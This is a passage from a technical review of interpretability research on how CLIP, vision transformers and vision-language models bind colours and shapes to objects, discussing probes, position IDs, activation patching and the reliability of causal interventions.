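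Other results fit this explanation. The linear map that Koishigarina and colleagues used to repair CLIP's matching worked for familiar colour–shape pairs but failed for held-out ones. In *CLIP Models Generalize Less Than Compositional Benchmarks Suggest*, Peng, Uselis and colleagues tested nine versions of CLIP on synthetic data and found that accuracy fell steadily as the share of unseen pairs rose. They also found that a repaired model can do well on the attribute test of ARO, the benchmark of correct and altered captions, by preferring familiar pairs. About 80% of the correct captions, but only 42% of the swapped ones, overlap with pairs in COCO, which is often used as training data for repairing CLIP. When the researchers kept only the items without this imbalance, the ranking of the methods changed.

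An older observation that doesn't rely on caption matching comes from *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (2022). Its image generator can reconstruct a picture from the picture's CLIP embedding, but the reconstructions often mixed up which attribute belonged to which object. The researchers suspected that the embedding does not explicitly bind attributes to objects. The probing results rule out the strongest version of that idea, that the embedding lacks this information entirely. But a generator that had to learn each pair separately might well make such mistakes even if the embedding contained the information.

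However, the claim that complexity causes failed matching is still an inference, because no experiment has made a model's binding function simpler while leaving everything else unchanged. Complexity also explains failure on new pairs better than failure on familiar ones. CLIP does little better than chance even on simple shapes in ordinary colours. It could have memorised the match for many of these pairs if its training had rewarded that, so a full explanation also has to cover why it didn't.

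### Geometry or data

Kang and colleagues blame CLIP's geometry, and part of their proof concerns single objects. They assume that making a car red shifts its embedding by a fixed multiple of the text embedding for "red", and that making a ball red shifts the ball's embedding by the same amount. This rules out any remainder that depends on the pair. When they added random noise, the embeddings of swapped scenes remained almost identical. But unlike random noise, a product term is the same in every picture of a red car, so an encoder can use it even if it is small.

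The models trained from scratch are another counterexample to the claim that no training can help, because they use cosine similarity and recognise both values and objects. This counterexample doesn't apply to Kang and colleagues' separate arguments about spatial relations and negation.

Gurung, Hoffmann and Brox (2025), in *Common Data Properties Limit Object-Attribute Binding in CLIP*, blame the training data. They trained small CLIP models on pictures of handwritten digits that varied in six attributes, including colour, size and rotation. To make the data realistic, they examined 100 captioned photographs from the web and copied how often a picture shows several objects, how many of them the caption mentions and how fully it describes them. They then searched for the settings that gave the best binding. For three of the attributes, the table shows the percentage of cases in which the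 model preferred the right caption to one with that attribute swapped. Guessing would score 50%.

| training data | model and batch size | colour | size | rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| realistic | small | 50 | 54 | 51 |
| realistic | large | 55 | 65 | 74 |
| ideal | small | 95 | 91 | 92 |
| ideal | large | 100 | 98 | 100 |

In the ideal data, every picture shows two digits and every caption describes both, with an average of 3.5 attributes each. Describing fewer attributes gives the model too few chances to learn binding. Describing more also hurts, probably because the model can then identify the picture from the list of attributes without learning which belong to which digit. Binding suffered most when captions tended to focus on one prominent object. It was very poor when more than 75% of the pictures had such an object, and over 90% of the photographs did. Adding deliberately swapped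 captions to the realistic data raised the colour score to 77%, well below the 95% that ideal data achieved without them.

This account, like Lo's calculation of how little CLIP's training rewards the pairings, explains why CLIP fails on pairs it has seen, which complexity does not explain. Gurung and colleagues also tested their models on held-out pairs and found the same trends, which they take as a sign that the models had learned compositional representations. But they held out only eight of the 70 combinations of colour and digit, so the models had seen 89% of them. The models of Uselis and colleagues needed to see 30% to 50% of combinations, and even web-scale data may not cover that large a share. Better captions might therefore teach CLIP to match the pairs they mention without teaching it a rule that extends to other pairs.

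## How do patches and tokens keep several objects apart?

A vision transformer can represent a red cube and a blue sphere in different patch tokens. This is probably why the probes in *Formalizing the Binding Problem* recovered far more about objects from DINOv2's patch tokens than from its summary token. But an object usually covers several patches, so the model still has to represent which patches belong together. If a question mentions "the cube", a vision-language model also has to find the patches that show it.

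### Pairs of patches

Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, trained probes to predict whether two patches show the same object, a property they call IsSameObject. They used photographs from ADE20K, a collection in which every object has a labelled outline. If $x$ and $y$ are the embeddings of the two patches, and $\sigma$ turns a score into a probability, the main probes are

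$$\begin{aligned}
\text{linear:}\quad & \sigma(w\cdot x + w\cdot y + b)\\
\text{diagonal:}\quad & \sigma\Big(\sum_i w_i x_i y_i + b\Big)\\
\text{quadratic:}\quad & \sigma(x^\top W y + b)\\
\text{class-based:}\quad & p(x)\cdot p(y)
\end{aligned}$$

The diagonal probe multiplies each coordinate of one patch only by the same coordinate of the other, while the quadratic probe can multiply any coordinate by any other. In the class-based probe, $p(x)$ lists the probabilities that the patch shows a car, a tree and so on, so the score is high when both patches seem to show the same kind of thing. A variant uses individual objects instead of classes.

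On DINOv2-Large, the quadratic probe did best from the middle layers onwards, and the linear probe did much worse. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the model represents IsSameObject in quadratic form. But a linear probe would fail even with a very simple code, such as one coordinate that is 1 in every patch of the cube and −1 in every patch of the sphere.

| pair of patches | sum | product |
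|---|---|---|
| both from the cube | 2 | 1 |
| both from the sphere | −2 | 1 |
| one from each | 0 | −1 |

The product separates matching from non-matching pairs, but the sum can't, because the non-matching pair's sum falls between those of the two matching pairs. A linear probe on a single patch could read this code perfectly. The linear probe's failure on pairs therefore shows only that checking for a match requires a comparison. It isn't evidence of how the model stores the information.

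The quadratic form is still a sensible choice for the probe because attention scores have the same form. An attention layer computes a query $W_Q x$ and a key $W_K x$ for each patch $x$, and the attention from patch $x$ to patch $y$ depends on the dot product of $x$'s query and $y$'s key, $x^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, y$. The next attention layer could therefore use any signal that the quadratic probe finds, for example to gather information from other patches of the same object. In the middle layers, attention weights correlated only weakly with the probe's scores (0.16 to 0.20).

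The other comparisons are more informative. The quadratic probe beat the class-based one, so it wasn't just matching patches from objects of the same class, such as two cars. It also beat cosine similarity, so it found more than general resemblance between patches.

### Differences between models

Most pairs of patches come from different objects, so a probe that always predicts "different" is right 72.6% of the time. The last column of the table rescales accuracy so that this baseline is 0 and a perfect score is 1.

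| model | accuracy | rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large | 90.2% | 0.64 |
| DINOv2-Giant | 88.8% | 0.59 |
| DINOv2-Small | 86.7% | 0.51 |
| classifier trained on ImageNet labels | 84.2% | 0.42 |
| CLIP | 82.9% | 0.38 |
| MAE | 76.3% | 0.14 |

MAE, which learned by reconstructing hidden parts of pictures, scored 76.3%, slightly below the 77.2% that Li and colleagues got by setting a single threshold on the distance between two patch embeddings. MAE is a vision transformer of about the same size as the CLIP model and the ImageNet classifier, so its low score suggests that the signal depends on what a model learns, not just on its architecture.

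The gap between DINOv2 and CLIP is harder to interpret because CLIP had less context for each patch. To give both models the same grid of patches, the researchers enlarged each picture and cut it into several crops for CLIP, but gave DINOv2 the whole picture.

### Shuffling the signal

To test whether the signal matters, Li and colleagues used the trained probe to split each patch embedding at layer 18 of DINOv2-Large into a "binding" part and a remainder. They then shuffled the binding parts among a picture's patches and trained new linear classifiers to divide the picture into regions. They scored the classifiers by the average overlap between predicted and true regions.

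| | regions by class | regions by individual object |
|---|---|---|
| unchanged | 44.1 | 35.1 |
| half of the binding parts shuffled | 41.0 | 31.4 |
| all of the binding parts shuffled | 39.2 | 28.2 |
| binding parts averaged over each true object | 43.6 | 37.0 |

Shuffling everything lowered the score for individual objects by 20% and the score for classes by 11%, as expected if the shuffled part records which object a patch belongs to. It also raised DINOv2's training loss from 0.618 to 0.675. But shuffling any sizeable part of the embeddings would do some damage, so shuffling a random part of the same size would have been a useful control. The improvement in the last row is weak evidence because the researchers used the true outlines to compute the averages, which reveals part of the answer. Li and colleagues say they have not established a causal link between object binding and performance.

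### Objects or neighbourhoods

Two patches of the same object are usually close together, so a probe could score well just by matching nearby patches. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, measured how the probe's output depends on distance. On DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2, the probe's probability that two patches of one large object belonged together fell from 0.74 when they were less than three patches apart to 0.50 when they were more than 22 apart. Singal trained the probe on equal numbers of matching and non-matching pairs, so a probe with no information would output 0.50.

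For a pair at distance $d$, the probability roughly follows

$$P(\text{same}\mid d) = a\,e^{-d/\lambda} + c$$

On photographs from COCO, $\lambda$ was about 5.5 patches and the floor $c$ was about 0.43 for DINOv3; for CLIP they were about 7.6 patches and 0.42. The probe recognised 97.5% of matching pairs in objects of two to four patches but only 61.6% in objects of 64 or more. Distance seems to explain most of why binding is worse in large objects, because the curves were similar for small and large objects.

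Singal concludes that the signal is mainly local coherence, plus a weaker component that depends on an object's class and doesn't fade with distance. The probe was 12 to 13 percentage points worse at separating two objects of the same class than two of different classes. A classifier based on cosine similarity was about 5 or 6 points worse.

Some of the decline with distance may come from the probe. In ordinary photographs, patches of different objects are on average further apart than patches of one object, and patch embeddings contain information about position. A probe can therefore learn to treat distance as evidence against a match. Singal controlled for distance and object size when evaluating the probes but didn't match the training pairs for distance. Singal takes the decline's appearance with three kinds of probe as evidence that it comes from the representation, but all three could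 have learned the same shortcut. Training on matching and non-matching pairs at equal distances would remove this shortcut. The floor is also hard to interpret without the corresponding probability for patches of different objects that are equally far apart.

Li and colleagues give examples that nearness alone doesn't explain. Their probe told overlapping deer apart in one picture and linked disconnected regions of the same deer. In a picture with two identical red cars, it separated the cars in the middle layers of DINOv2 but increasingly merged them in later layers. They suggest that the model first uses position to keep objects apart and later discards it in favour of class. Singal's results for DINOv2 don't clearly support this. The difference between same-class and different-class pairs was largest halfway through the network, at 13.5 points, and smallest in the last layer, at 4.0. The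 two measures aren't equivalent, since a layer that separates all objects badly will also show a small difference, but a picture of two identical cars is weak evidence for a general claim about depth.

The signal therefore reflects more than resemblance or nearness, but it isn't a reliable label for whole objects. This unreliability matters less for CLEVR's small solids than for a large object such as a building that fills half of a photograph.

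### Grouping leaves out the colour

Even a perfect IsSameObject signal would not show that the cube is red. Suppose one picture shows a red cube on the left and a blue sphere on the right, and another shows a blue cube and a red sphere in the same places. The correct answer for every pair of patches is the same in both pictures, so the answers can't be used to distinguish them.

To name the cube's colour, a model also needs to recognise the cube from some of its patches and read the colour from patches in the same group. One edge patch of a plainly coloured solid may show both the colour and part of the outline, so grouping matters more when the evidence for colour and shape is in different patches. Li and colleagues didn't test whether DINOv2 combines its groups with colours and shapes in this way. Research on vision-language models comes closer to testing this, because researchers can ask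 these models about a particular object and change their activations before they answer.

### Tags in language models

Much of this research borrows an idea from work on language models. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) gave models short passages that placed Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then asked which city one of them lived in. They found that the models attach a shared tag, or binding ID, to the tokens for Alice and France, and a different one to those for Bob and Thailand. To answer a question about Bob, the model retrieves the country with Bob's tag.

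The tags are vectors added to the representation of the word. For a country $a$ in pair $k$, the activation is approximately

$$\Gamma(a,k) = f(a) + b(k)$$

where $f(a)$ depends only on the country and $b(k)$ only on the pair. Names have the same structure with their own vectors. This makes a clear prediction, which Feng and Steinhardt tested on a version of LLaMA with about 30 billion parameters. When they exchanged the tags of the two countries, the model gave the original answers at most 3% of the time, compared with at least 99% before. Exchanging the tags of the two names had the same effect. When they exchanged both, the original pairings returned, and accuracy was at least 97%. Random vectors changed almost nothing.

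Addition is enough here because each word keeps its own vector. With a red cube and a blue sphere, the four tokens would hold red + tag 1, cube + tag 1, blue + tag 2 and sphere + tag 2. Swapping the colours changes two of these vectors but not the sum of all four. A researcher who averages the tokens before probing could therefore find only a bag of concepts, even if the model represents every pairing.

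### Position IDs

*Visual Symbolic Mechanisms* (Assouel, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) found that vision-language models similarly mark each object in a picture by its place in the scene, using tags called position IDs. Like binding IDs, these tags are content-free, so the ID for the left-hand object is the same whether that object is an orange triangle or a purple heart.

In Assouel and colleagues' main task, the model completes a description of a picture. If the picture shows an orange triangle on the left and a purple triangle on the right, the prompt might be "There is an orange triangle and a", and the model should continue with "purple triangle". They propose that three sets of attention heads, acting in sequence, produce this answer. Each layer has several heads, and each head computes its own attention weights and uses them to copy information between tokens.

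1. **ID retrieval heads** match the words "orange triangle" to the right image patches and copy the position ID for "left" to those words.
2. **ID selection heads** use this at the last token of the prompt to work out the position ID of the object still to be described, which is "right".
3. **Feature retrieval heads** use "right" as a query, find the patches whose keys match it, and copy their colour and shape to the last token.

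The researchers first compared the similarities between activations with those they would expect if the activations encoded position or features. In Qwen2-VL, activations at the words for an object matched its position best in layers 14 to 17. At the last token, activations matched the target's position best in layers 18 to 21 and its colour and shape best in layers 23 to 26. This is the expected order, but it doesn't show that the model uses the position to find the features.

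### Which heads do the work

To find the heads responsible, the researchers used activation patching, copying the output of individual heads from a run on a second picture into the run on the original. The second picture contained the same two triangles with their positions swapped, and the prompt was the same, so the correct answer was "purple" in both runs. If a head at the last token carried the colour of the answer, copying its output would change nothing. If it carried the position, the patched model would answer "orange", because the triangle on the left in the original picture is orange.

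In the test of the feature retrieval heads, the pictures differed only in the colour of the target, for example purple in one and pink in the other. Copying the output of one of these heads from the pink picture to the purple one should move the answer towards "pink".

The score for each head measures how much patching favours the predicted answer $a^*$ over the original answer $a$:

$$s = \big(M_{\text{patched}}[a^*] - M_{\text{patched}}[a]\big) - \big(M_{\text{original}}[a^*] - M_{\text{original}}[a]\big)$$

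where $M[a]$ is the model's logit for $a$. In Qwen2-VL, the retrieval heads were mostly in layers 12 to 16, the selection heads in layers 18 and 19, and the feature retrieval heads in layers 20 to 27. Assouel and colleagues found the three sets in all seven models they tested, from the Qwen and LLaVA families.

They then edited the position IDs directly. They estimated the IDs for "left" and "right" by averaging the relevant activations over many pictures, then subtracted one and added the other. In photorealistic scenes with two coloured animals, this switched the answer to the other animal's colour more than 79% of the time for each set of heads in each model. These are the best results from the edit strengths and numbers of heads they tried, so they may be somewhat optimistic.

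Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in an earlier version of *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, tested the last step more directly. They showed Qwen2-VL four objects and asked for the colour of one of them, identified by shape. When they swapped the position IDs in the keys of two objects' patches, the model named the other object's colour in 93% to 99% of cases. This worked when they edited only the layers with feature retrieval heads, and was far less effective when they edited earlier layers or all layers at once. The colours in the picture hadn't changed, so this is strong evidence that the model uses a separate record of an object's position to find its colour.

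The IDs also transfer between tasks. Assouel and colleagues took IDs from the description task and added them while models answered questions such as which colour is directly above a given object. Accuracy rose in all five models that had room to improve. In a counting task, turning off the 250 highest-scoring of 2,560 heads reduced the accuracy of a large Qwen2.5-VL model to zero, while turning off the 500 lowest-scoring heads left it close to 70%. This comparison is less convincing, because the lowest-scoring heads may not do much in any task.

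The position that an ID depends on can be an object's place relative to the other objects, rather than a fixed place in the picture. The researchers put four objects in a square and moved the square around a three-by-three grid, so that the central cell held the square's bottom-right object in one picture and its top-left object in another. In the Qwen models, the ID depended mainly on relative position. In the LLaVA models, the difference between relative and absolute position was less clear.

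### Why shared colours cause errors

Models describe scenes less accurately when the objects share colours and shapes. Assouel and colleagues found that position information was also weaker in such scenes, both at the words describing objects and at the last token. This fits the first of the three steps, since "red square" partly matches every red object and every square. These same kinds of distractors drew attention in Haputhanthri and colleagues' search task.

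To test whether weak position IDs cause the errors, they averaged the outputs of the ID selection heads across successful trials with distinct objects and used these averages in trials where objects shared features. The last column of the table gives the share of the accuracy gap that this closed.

| | distinct objects | shared features | shared features, with replaced IDs | gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
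| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 70.3% | 27.5% | 32.1% | 11% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 75.0% | 41.2% | 51.6% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 91.2% | 69.0% | 80.1% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 89.9% | 51.2% | 62.3% | 29% |

In the earlier version, a similar edit to the whole activation at Qwen2-VL's last token closed about half the gap for both 9 and 16 objects.

Assouel and colleagues overstate their result when they say that binding errors can be traced directly to failures of these mechanisms, because the edit leaves half or more of the gap in every model in the table. The edit also supplies the correct location of the missing object, so it would help with any error that arises before that point, such as losing track of which objects the prompt has already mentioned. The improvement shows that the last step often works when it receives a good ID. The remaining errors could come from the last step itself, or from average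 IDs that don't quite suit the new scene.

### Where the positions come from

Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, asked whether the position information comes from the image encoder or the language model. They used images of three objects in a row or column, with questions such as "What colour is the square to the left of the green one?" Patching the last token of Qwen2-VL at layers 20 to 22 transferred the position of the answer, and patching it at later layers transferred the colour. This is nearly the same sequence that Assouel and colleagues had found.

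The researchers then trained linear probes on the image encoder's output to predict whether a patch belonged to the left, middle or right object. The probes were almost perfect on new pictures. When applied to the background, the probes also labelled the patches above and below the left-hand square as "left", so the labels formed vertical strips across the picture.

Cui and colleagues exchanged the left and right position information in Qwen2-VL while keeping the colours in place. When they did this for whole strips, the model named the square on the wrong side. Changing only the patches that showed the squares had no reliable effect. This seems to conflict with Assouel and colleagues' conclusion that the IDs are in the objects' own patches. The results may differ because Assouel and colleagues changed the keys in all the layers that look up features, while Cui and colleagues replaced the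 patch vectors at one layer at a time and left the background to supply the original order.

The language model can partly make up for missing position information. Cui and colleagues replaced each square's embeddings with those of a square of the same colour shown alone in the centre, and the background with that of an empty picture. Qwen2-VL's accuracy fell from 100% to 60%, still well above the 33% expected from guessing. Exchanging information between the squares' own patches in the middle layers now did change the answer, so the language model had built its own record of the order there. This seemed to be the main mechanism in Pixtral, which may explain why Pixtral got only 55% of the questions about squares right even with its original embeddings.

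Cui and colleagues also tried to correct errors on photographs by adding the probes' directions to every image token. This fixed 54.5% of a small Qwen2-VL model's errors and 40.2% of Gemma-3's, compared with 13.1% and 9.6% for random directions. But they chose the best strength separately for each photograph. When they chose the strength in advance on other photographs, the edit fixed 33 of 114 errors across the two models, and random directions fixed 16. It's also unclear why the edit works. Their formula, as written, makes the same addition to every image token, so it can't mark one token as further left than another.

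Other follow-ups suggest the details vary. Saravanan, Tapaswi and Gandhi (2025), in *Investigating Mechanisms for In-Context Vision Language Binding*, found that an object's image tokens share a binding ID with the words that refer to it. *Language Elicits Emergent Symbol Processing in Vision Foundation Models* describes a three-stage mechanism in a vision transformer that receives the question along with the image. This kind of processing may therefore not need a separate language model.

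In *Seeing to Generalize* (2026), models trained only on text used position to bind attributes, while models also trained on images copied the colour itself to the token for the shape. The model can then read the colour there without using a binding ID to look it up. For large models, the only evidence is that probes read colour more accurately from shape tokens after training on images. Feng and Steinhardt also found one question-answering task in which language models bound facts directly, without binding IDs.

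### A shared signal or a place

Li and colleagues describe a relation between patches, while Assouel and colleagues describe an address that leads from a word to an object. Both could depend on a tag shared by every patch of an object. Comparing tags would show which patches belong together, and searching for a tag would retrieve the object. Li and colleagues assume something like this when they split each embedding into a feature part and a binding part, an idea they take partly from Feng and Steinhardt.

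The strips show that the position code of Cui and colleagues is not a tag of this kind. A background patch above the red square counts as "left" just as the square does, but it isn't part of the square. A code for position alone could also be a simpler explanation for one of Li and colleagues' results. They subtracted the embeddings of one car from those of three identical copies, patch by patch, and found that the differences formed a separate cluster for each copy. They interpret the clusters as object identities, but each copy was also in a different place.

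The scenes used to study position IDs don't separate the two accounts, because their objects are spaced apart in rows, columns or grids, or placed side by side. A red ring around a blue disc would be a better test. The ring and disc have the same centre, so an address such as "left" or "middle" can't distinguish them, but a signal that groups patches by object could. If a model names the ring's colour correctly, a researcher could swap the ring's and the disc's tags in the keys and see whether the answer changes to blue.

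## Does the model use what the probe finds?

Swapping two objects' tags and checking the answer tests whether the model uses those tags, which a probe cannot do. A probe shows that information can be decoded from the activations, but not that the model's later layers use it. In the Apple study, for example, probes could read the colours of background objects, but their accuracy doesn't show whether those colours affected the reply.

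A probe can also miss information the model uses when that information is spread over several tokens or has a form the probe can't decode.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found mismatches in both directions between what a probe can decode and what affects the output of one small model. They fine-tuned a 12-layer vision transformer to count up to ten black squares and rectangles, and trained linear probes to predict the count from single tokens. They then ran the model on a picture of a square and a rectangle, and on a copy without the rectangle. They copied a token's activations from the first run into the same place in the second, one layer at a time.

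In the middle layers, copying the square's token from one picture to the other changed the model's count from 1 to 2, although both pictures contained the same square. The token must have carried some information about the rest of the picture, yet probes could barely read the count from such tokens. That information seems to have been imprecise, because when the first picture had three objects and the second only one of them, copying that object's token raised the count to 2 but never to 3.

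In the final layers, probes read the count from object tokens with over 90% accuracy, but copying these tokens changed nothing. This is partly because the classifier in a standard vision transformer reads only the summary token, so an object token cannot affect the answer after the last attention step. Probes also read the count from the summary token with over 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but copying that token worked only in the final layers. Huang and Chang suggest that attention was still writing information from the object tokens into the summary token. If so, copying a token can fail because the model restores the original information from elsewhere.

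### Probes and answers on the same pictures

*Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen3-VL-8B's answers about diagrams of five coloured nodes joined by arrows with the predictions of linear probes trained on the model's hidden states. The questions and probes covered the same 11 properties, such as the colour of node A. The first probes predicted the colour in a patch whether or not the patch showed node A. The researchers corrected this by adding training diagrams without a node A, for which the correct output was "absent".

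| property | chance | model's answers | where probes could read it best |
|---|---|---|---|
| colour of node A | 12.5% | 95.5% | image patches near the node |
| number of nodes labelled A | 20% | 78.7% | image patches almost everywhere, including the background |
| colour of the edge from A to B | 12.5% | 80.6% | words in the question that name the nodes |
| direction of that edge | 50% | 53.9% | words in the question that name the nodes |

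Probes on the image encoder did little better than chance on the edge properties. In the language model, probe accuracy rose sharply at the words that specify the nodes, presumably because attention gathers the relevant information there. Probes could read the edge's direction up to the final layer, yet the model's answers were close to chance. On flowcharts, the answers were exactly at chance, and probes could read the direction only in the intermediate layers.

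Yoshida and colleagues conclude that the model may have the information but fail to use it. The question's wording could also explain part of the gap. The model had to choose between "forward" and "backward" without being given definitions, whereas the probe was trained on labelled examples of each.

Qwen3-VL-4B, a smaller model from the same family, did much better when asked where an arrow between two named shapes points. In *Investigating Relational Reasoning in VLMs*, Geetha, Rakhmasari and colleagues (2025) tested it on pictures of two to five coloured shapes, half of them joined by arrows. They trained probes on the model's attention maps, averaged over heads. They also re-rendered each picture with one object or relation missing.

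| question | model's answers | probe on attention maps | model's answers, altered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does this arrow point? | 92.1% | close to chance | 76.4% |
| Which objects are connected? | 51.2% | fairly accurate | 50.3% |
| Is there a green shape? | 96.8% | moderately accurate | 97.4% |
| Is there a green square? | 99.5% | good when present, poor when absent | 99.3% |

In the first row, the probe clearly missed information that the model uses. Attention maps don't record what information a token takes from the others, so we can infer little about the hidden states from this failure. For the same reason, the probe's poor performance on absent pairs is weak evidence for the limited binding that Geetha and colleagues infer from it, especially since the model answered questions about those pairs almost perfectly.

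They also conclude that the model doesn't use the picture to answer questions about colour and shape, because removing an element hardly changed its accuracy. But they generated the questions from each picture's own contents, so a model that relies on the picture should also stay accurate. Replacing the picture with a blank one would be a better test.

### Where readable information stops

In *SpatialProbe*, Yang, Yin and colleagues (2026) traced information from picture to answer in 18 open-weight vision-language models. They showed the models rendered tabletop scenes and asked about position, orientation and whether two blocky shapes fit together. They placed linear probes at four points: the object's image embedding, its image tokens inside the language model, the word that names it in the question, and the last token, which produces the answer. In the table, a score of 0 is chance and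 100 is perfect.

| | image embedding | image tokens | object's name | last token | model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| position | 88 | 94 | 86 | 84 | 51 |
| orientation | 49 | 58 | 52 | 54 | 15 |
| fit | 19 | 20 | 5 | 4 | 0 |

There is little information about fit, and most of it is gone by the object's name. Probes can still read position and orientation at the last token, so much of the loss happens between the probed layer and the output. When the question is which of two cubes is above the other, the answers seem to follow a simpler cue, which is how high each cube appears in the picture. They were right 90.0% of the time when the upper cube also appeared higher, and 34.8% when it didn't. The probes' accuracy stayed between 81% and 96%, though, as with the diagrams, they had the advantage of labelled examples.

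Yang and colleagues also edited the activations of the image tokens. On above-or-below questions, pushing these activations towards a different answer made the model give that answer 37.5 percentage points more often than a random edit of the same size did. Removing the corresponding information lowered accuracy by at most 6.4 points more than a random edit did. The copy of this information in the image tokens can therefore change the model's answer, even though the model doesn't depend much on that copy. The edits towards a different answer also went beyond the average activation for that answer, so they may overstate how much the information matters at its normal strength.

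### Three edits to one cube

Suppose a model is shown a picture of a red cube and a blue sphere and asked "What colour is the cube?" At some layer, it represents the cube as the vector $h = (2, 1)$. A colour probe has learned the direction $w = (0.6, 0.8)$, and its score is the dot product $w \cdot h$, which is 2 for this cube. Positive scores mean red and negative scores mean blue. In a second picture the colours are swapped, and the blue cube's vector is (−2, −1).

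Unknown to the researcher, the model's later layers use only the first coordinate and output "red" if it is positive. In each test, the researcher runs the model on the first picture up to this layer, edits the cube's vector and lets the run continue.

| edit | cube's vector | probe's score | model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (2, 1) | 2 | red |
| remove the probe's direction | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | red |
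| copy the whole vector from the second picture | (−2, −1) | −2 | blue |
| copy only the part along $w$ | (−0.4, −2.2) | −2 | blue |
| subtract $3w$ | (0.2, −1.4) | −1 | red |

Removing the probe's direction replaces $h$ with $h - (w \cdot h)\,w$, which projects the vector onto the probe's null space (the set of vectors that get a score of zero). A new probe could still find the colour after one round, because the same edit turns the blue cube's vector into (−0.8, 0.6), which is easy to tell from (0.8, −0.6). Iterative null-space projection trains a new probe on what remains, removes its direction too, and repeats until no linear probe does better than always guessing the most common value. Here the second round leaves (0, 0), which removes the colour along with anything else the two coordinates held. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) introduced the full test, which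 removes a property this way, finishes the run and measures how much worse the model performs.

A swap, or activation patching, can replace the whole vector $h$ with $h'$ from the second picture's run. It can also replace only the component along a direction $w$, which gives $h + (w \cdot h' - w \cdot h)\,w$. Swapping the whole vector needs no probe, but it also copies everything else that differs between the two cubes' vectors.

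The third method, steering, adds a multiple of a direction. In the last row, the probe predicts blue but the model still answers "red", because the probe's direction is only partly aligned with the one the model uses. Subtracting $4w$ would have changed the answer.

If the model uses the colour information here, removing it should reduce answers about the cube's colour to guessing but leave answers about its shape intact. Removing equally many random directions should do much less damage. A swap allows a more specific prediction, that the answer will change to "blue" rather than just become wrong. If the edit changes only the cube's colour, the model should still call the sphere blue. The position-ID swaps in Qwen2-VL passed the more specific test, because the model named the other object's colour. The edits to CLIP's scene embeddings tested how the embeddings are organised, not whether anything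 uses them.

### Removing too much or too little

Elazar and colleagues tried amnesic probing on BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words. The table shows results, in per cent, for three of the six properties they tested.

| property | probe accuracy | word prediction, unedited | random directions removed | property removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| part of speech (12 types) | 92.3 | 94.1 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
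| start of a phrase | 85.1 | 94.0 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| grammatical relation | 76.0 | 94.1 | 12.3 | 7.1 |

BERT clearly relied on part of speech at this point. The start of a phrase was easy to decode, but removing it did not lower BERT's accuracy. Across all six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removal lowered BERT's accuracy. But when the researchers hid the word that BERT had to predict, as in its training, removing phrase starts lowered accuracy slightly, from 57.7% to 56.9%, compared with 57.5% after removing random directions.

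In the last row, removing grammatical relations took out 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing 738 random dimensions was nearly as harmful. When the researchers then supplied the correct relation labels and retrained the output layer, accuracy recovered only to 73.8%, so the procedure had destroyed other information as well.

Correlated attributes can cause the same problem in pictures. If a colour probe trained on CoGenT's Condition A relies partly on shape, removing the probe's directions could make the model worse at finding "the cube", and those errors would look like evidence that the model uses colour. Training the probe on ordinary CLEVR scenes mostly avoids this.

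Yoshida and colleagues used a cruder form of removal. Wherever a probe did better than chance, they replaced the whole hidden state with an average over all pictures and positions. On flowcharts, this lowered accuracy on node colour by up to 76.8 points more than replacing the same number of random patches. They conclude that the signals the probes found contribute to the model's answers. But the edit also erased the node's label and everything else in those patches, so it shows that the model needs the patches, not that it uses the colour signal the probe found. The test was uninformative for edge direction because the model's answers were at chance even before the edit.

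### How reliable the edits are

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured how well such edits do what they are meant to do. They trained separate validation probes and used them to score each edit in two ways. Completeness, $C$, is how fully the edit changes the target property, and selectivity, $S$, is how little it changes other properties. (Hewitt and Liang's selectivity is a different measure.) Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two:

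$$R = \frac{2CS}{C + S}$$

An edit that does nothing is perfectly selective but has low completeness, so the harmonic mean of the two scores is low. The researchers tested six methods on BERT, using sentences whose verb must agree with a singular or plural subject. The final-layer results for three of the methods follow.

| method | completeness | selectivity | reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| remove number by null-space projection | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
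| switch singular and plural along the same kind of linear directions | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| switch them by following a nonlinear probe's gradient | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

The nonlinear edits were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9 and the linear switch in layers 10 to 12. No method was reliable in every layer. Stronger edits generally changed the target more fully but did more damage to other properties. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) explains that when an edit is strong, it is hard to tell whether the model's behaviour changed because of the target property or because of the damage to other properties.

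Canby and colleagues suggest that switching grammatical number works better than removing it because every English noun has a number, so no real sentence corresponds to the activations left after removal. This is also a good reason to change red to blue rather than delete red, since a picture can show a blue cube but not a cube with no colour at all.

Canby and colleagues' measure is limited because it uses probes to judge edits. In the cube example, subtracting $3w$ would change the prediction of any probe that had learned a similar direction, but the model would still answer "red". However, the researchers found that more reliable edits generally disrupted BERT's choice of verb more. This supports the measure for a property that BERT probably uses, but a researcher studying colour in a vision model would still have to check the model's answers.

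### Dormant pathways

A swap can also change the answer by a route that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that has three hidden units. Adapted to colour, the input $x$ is 1 for red and −1 for blue, the hidden vector is $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is

$$y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3$$

The first unit varies with colour, but its output weight is zero. The second can affect the output but is always zero. Only the third carries information about colour to the output.

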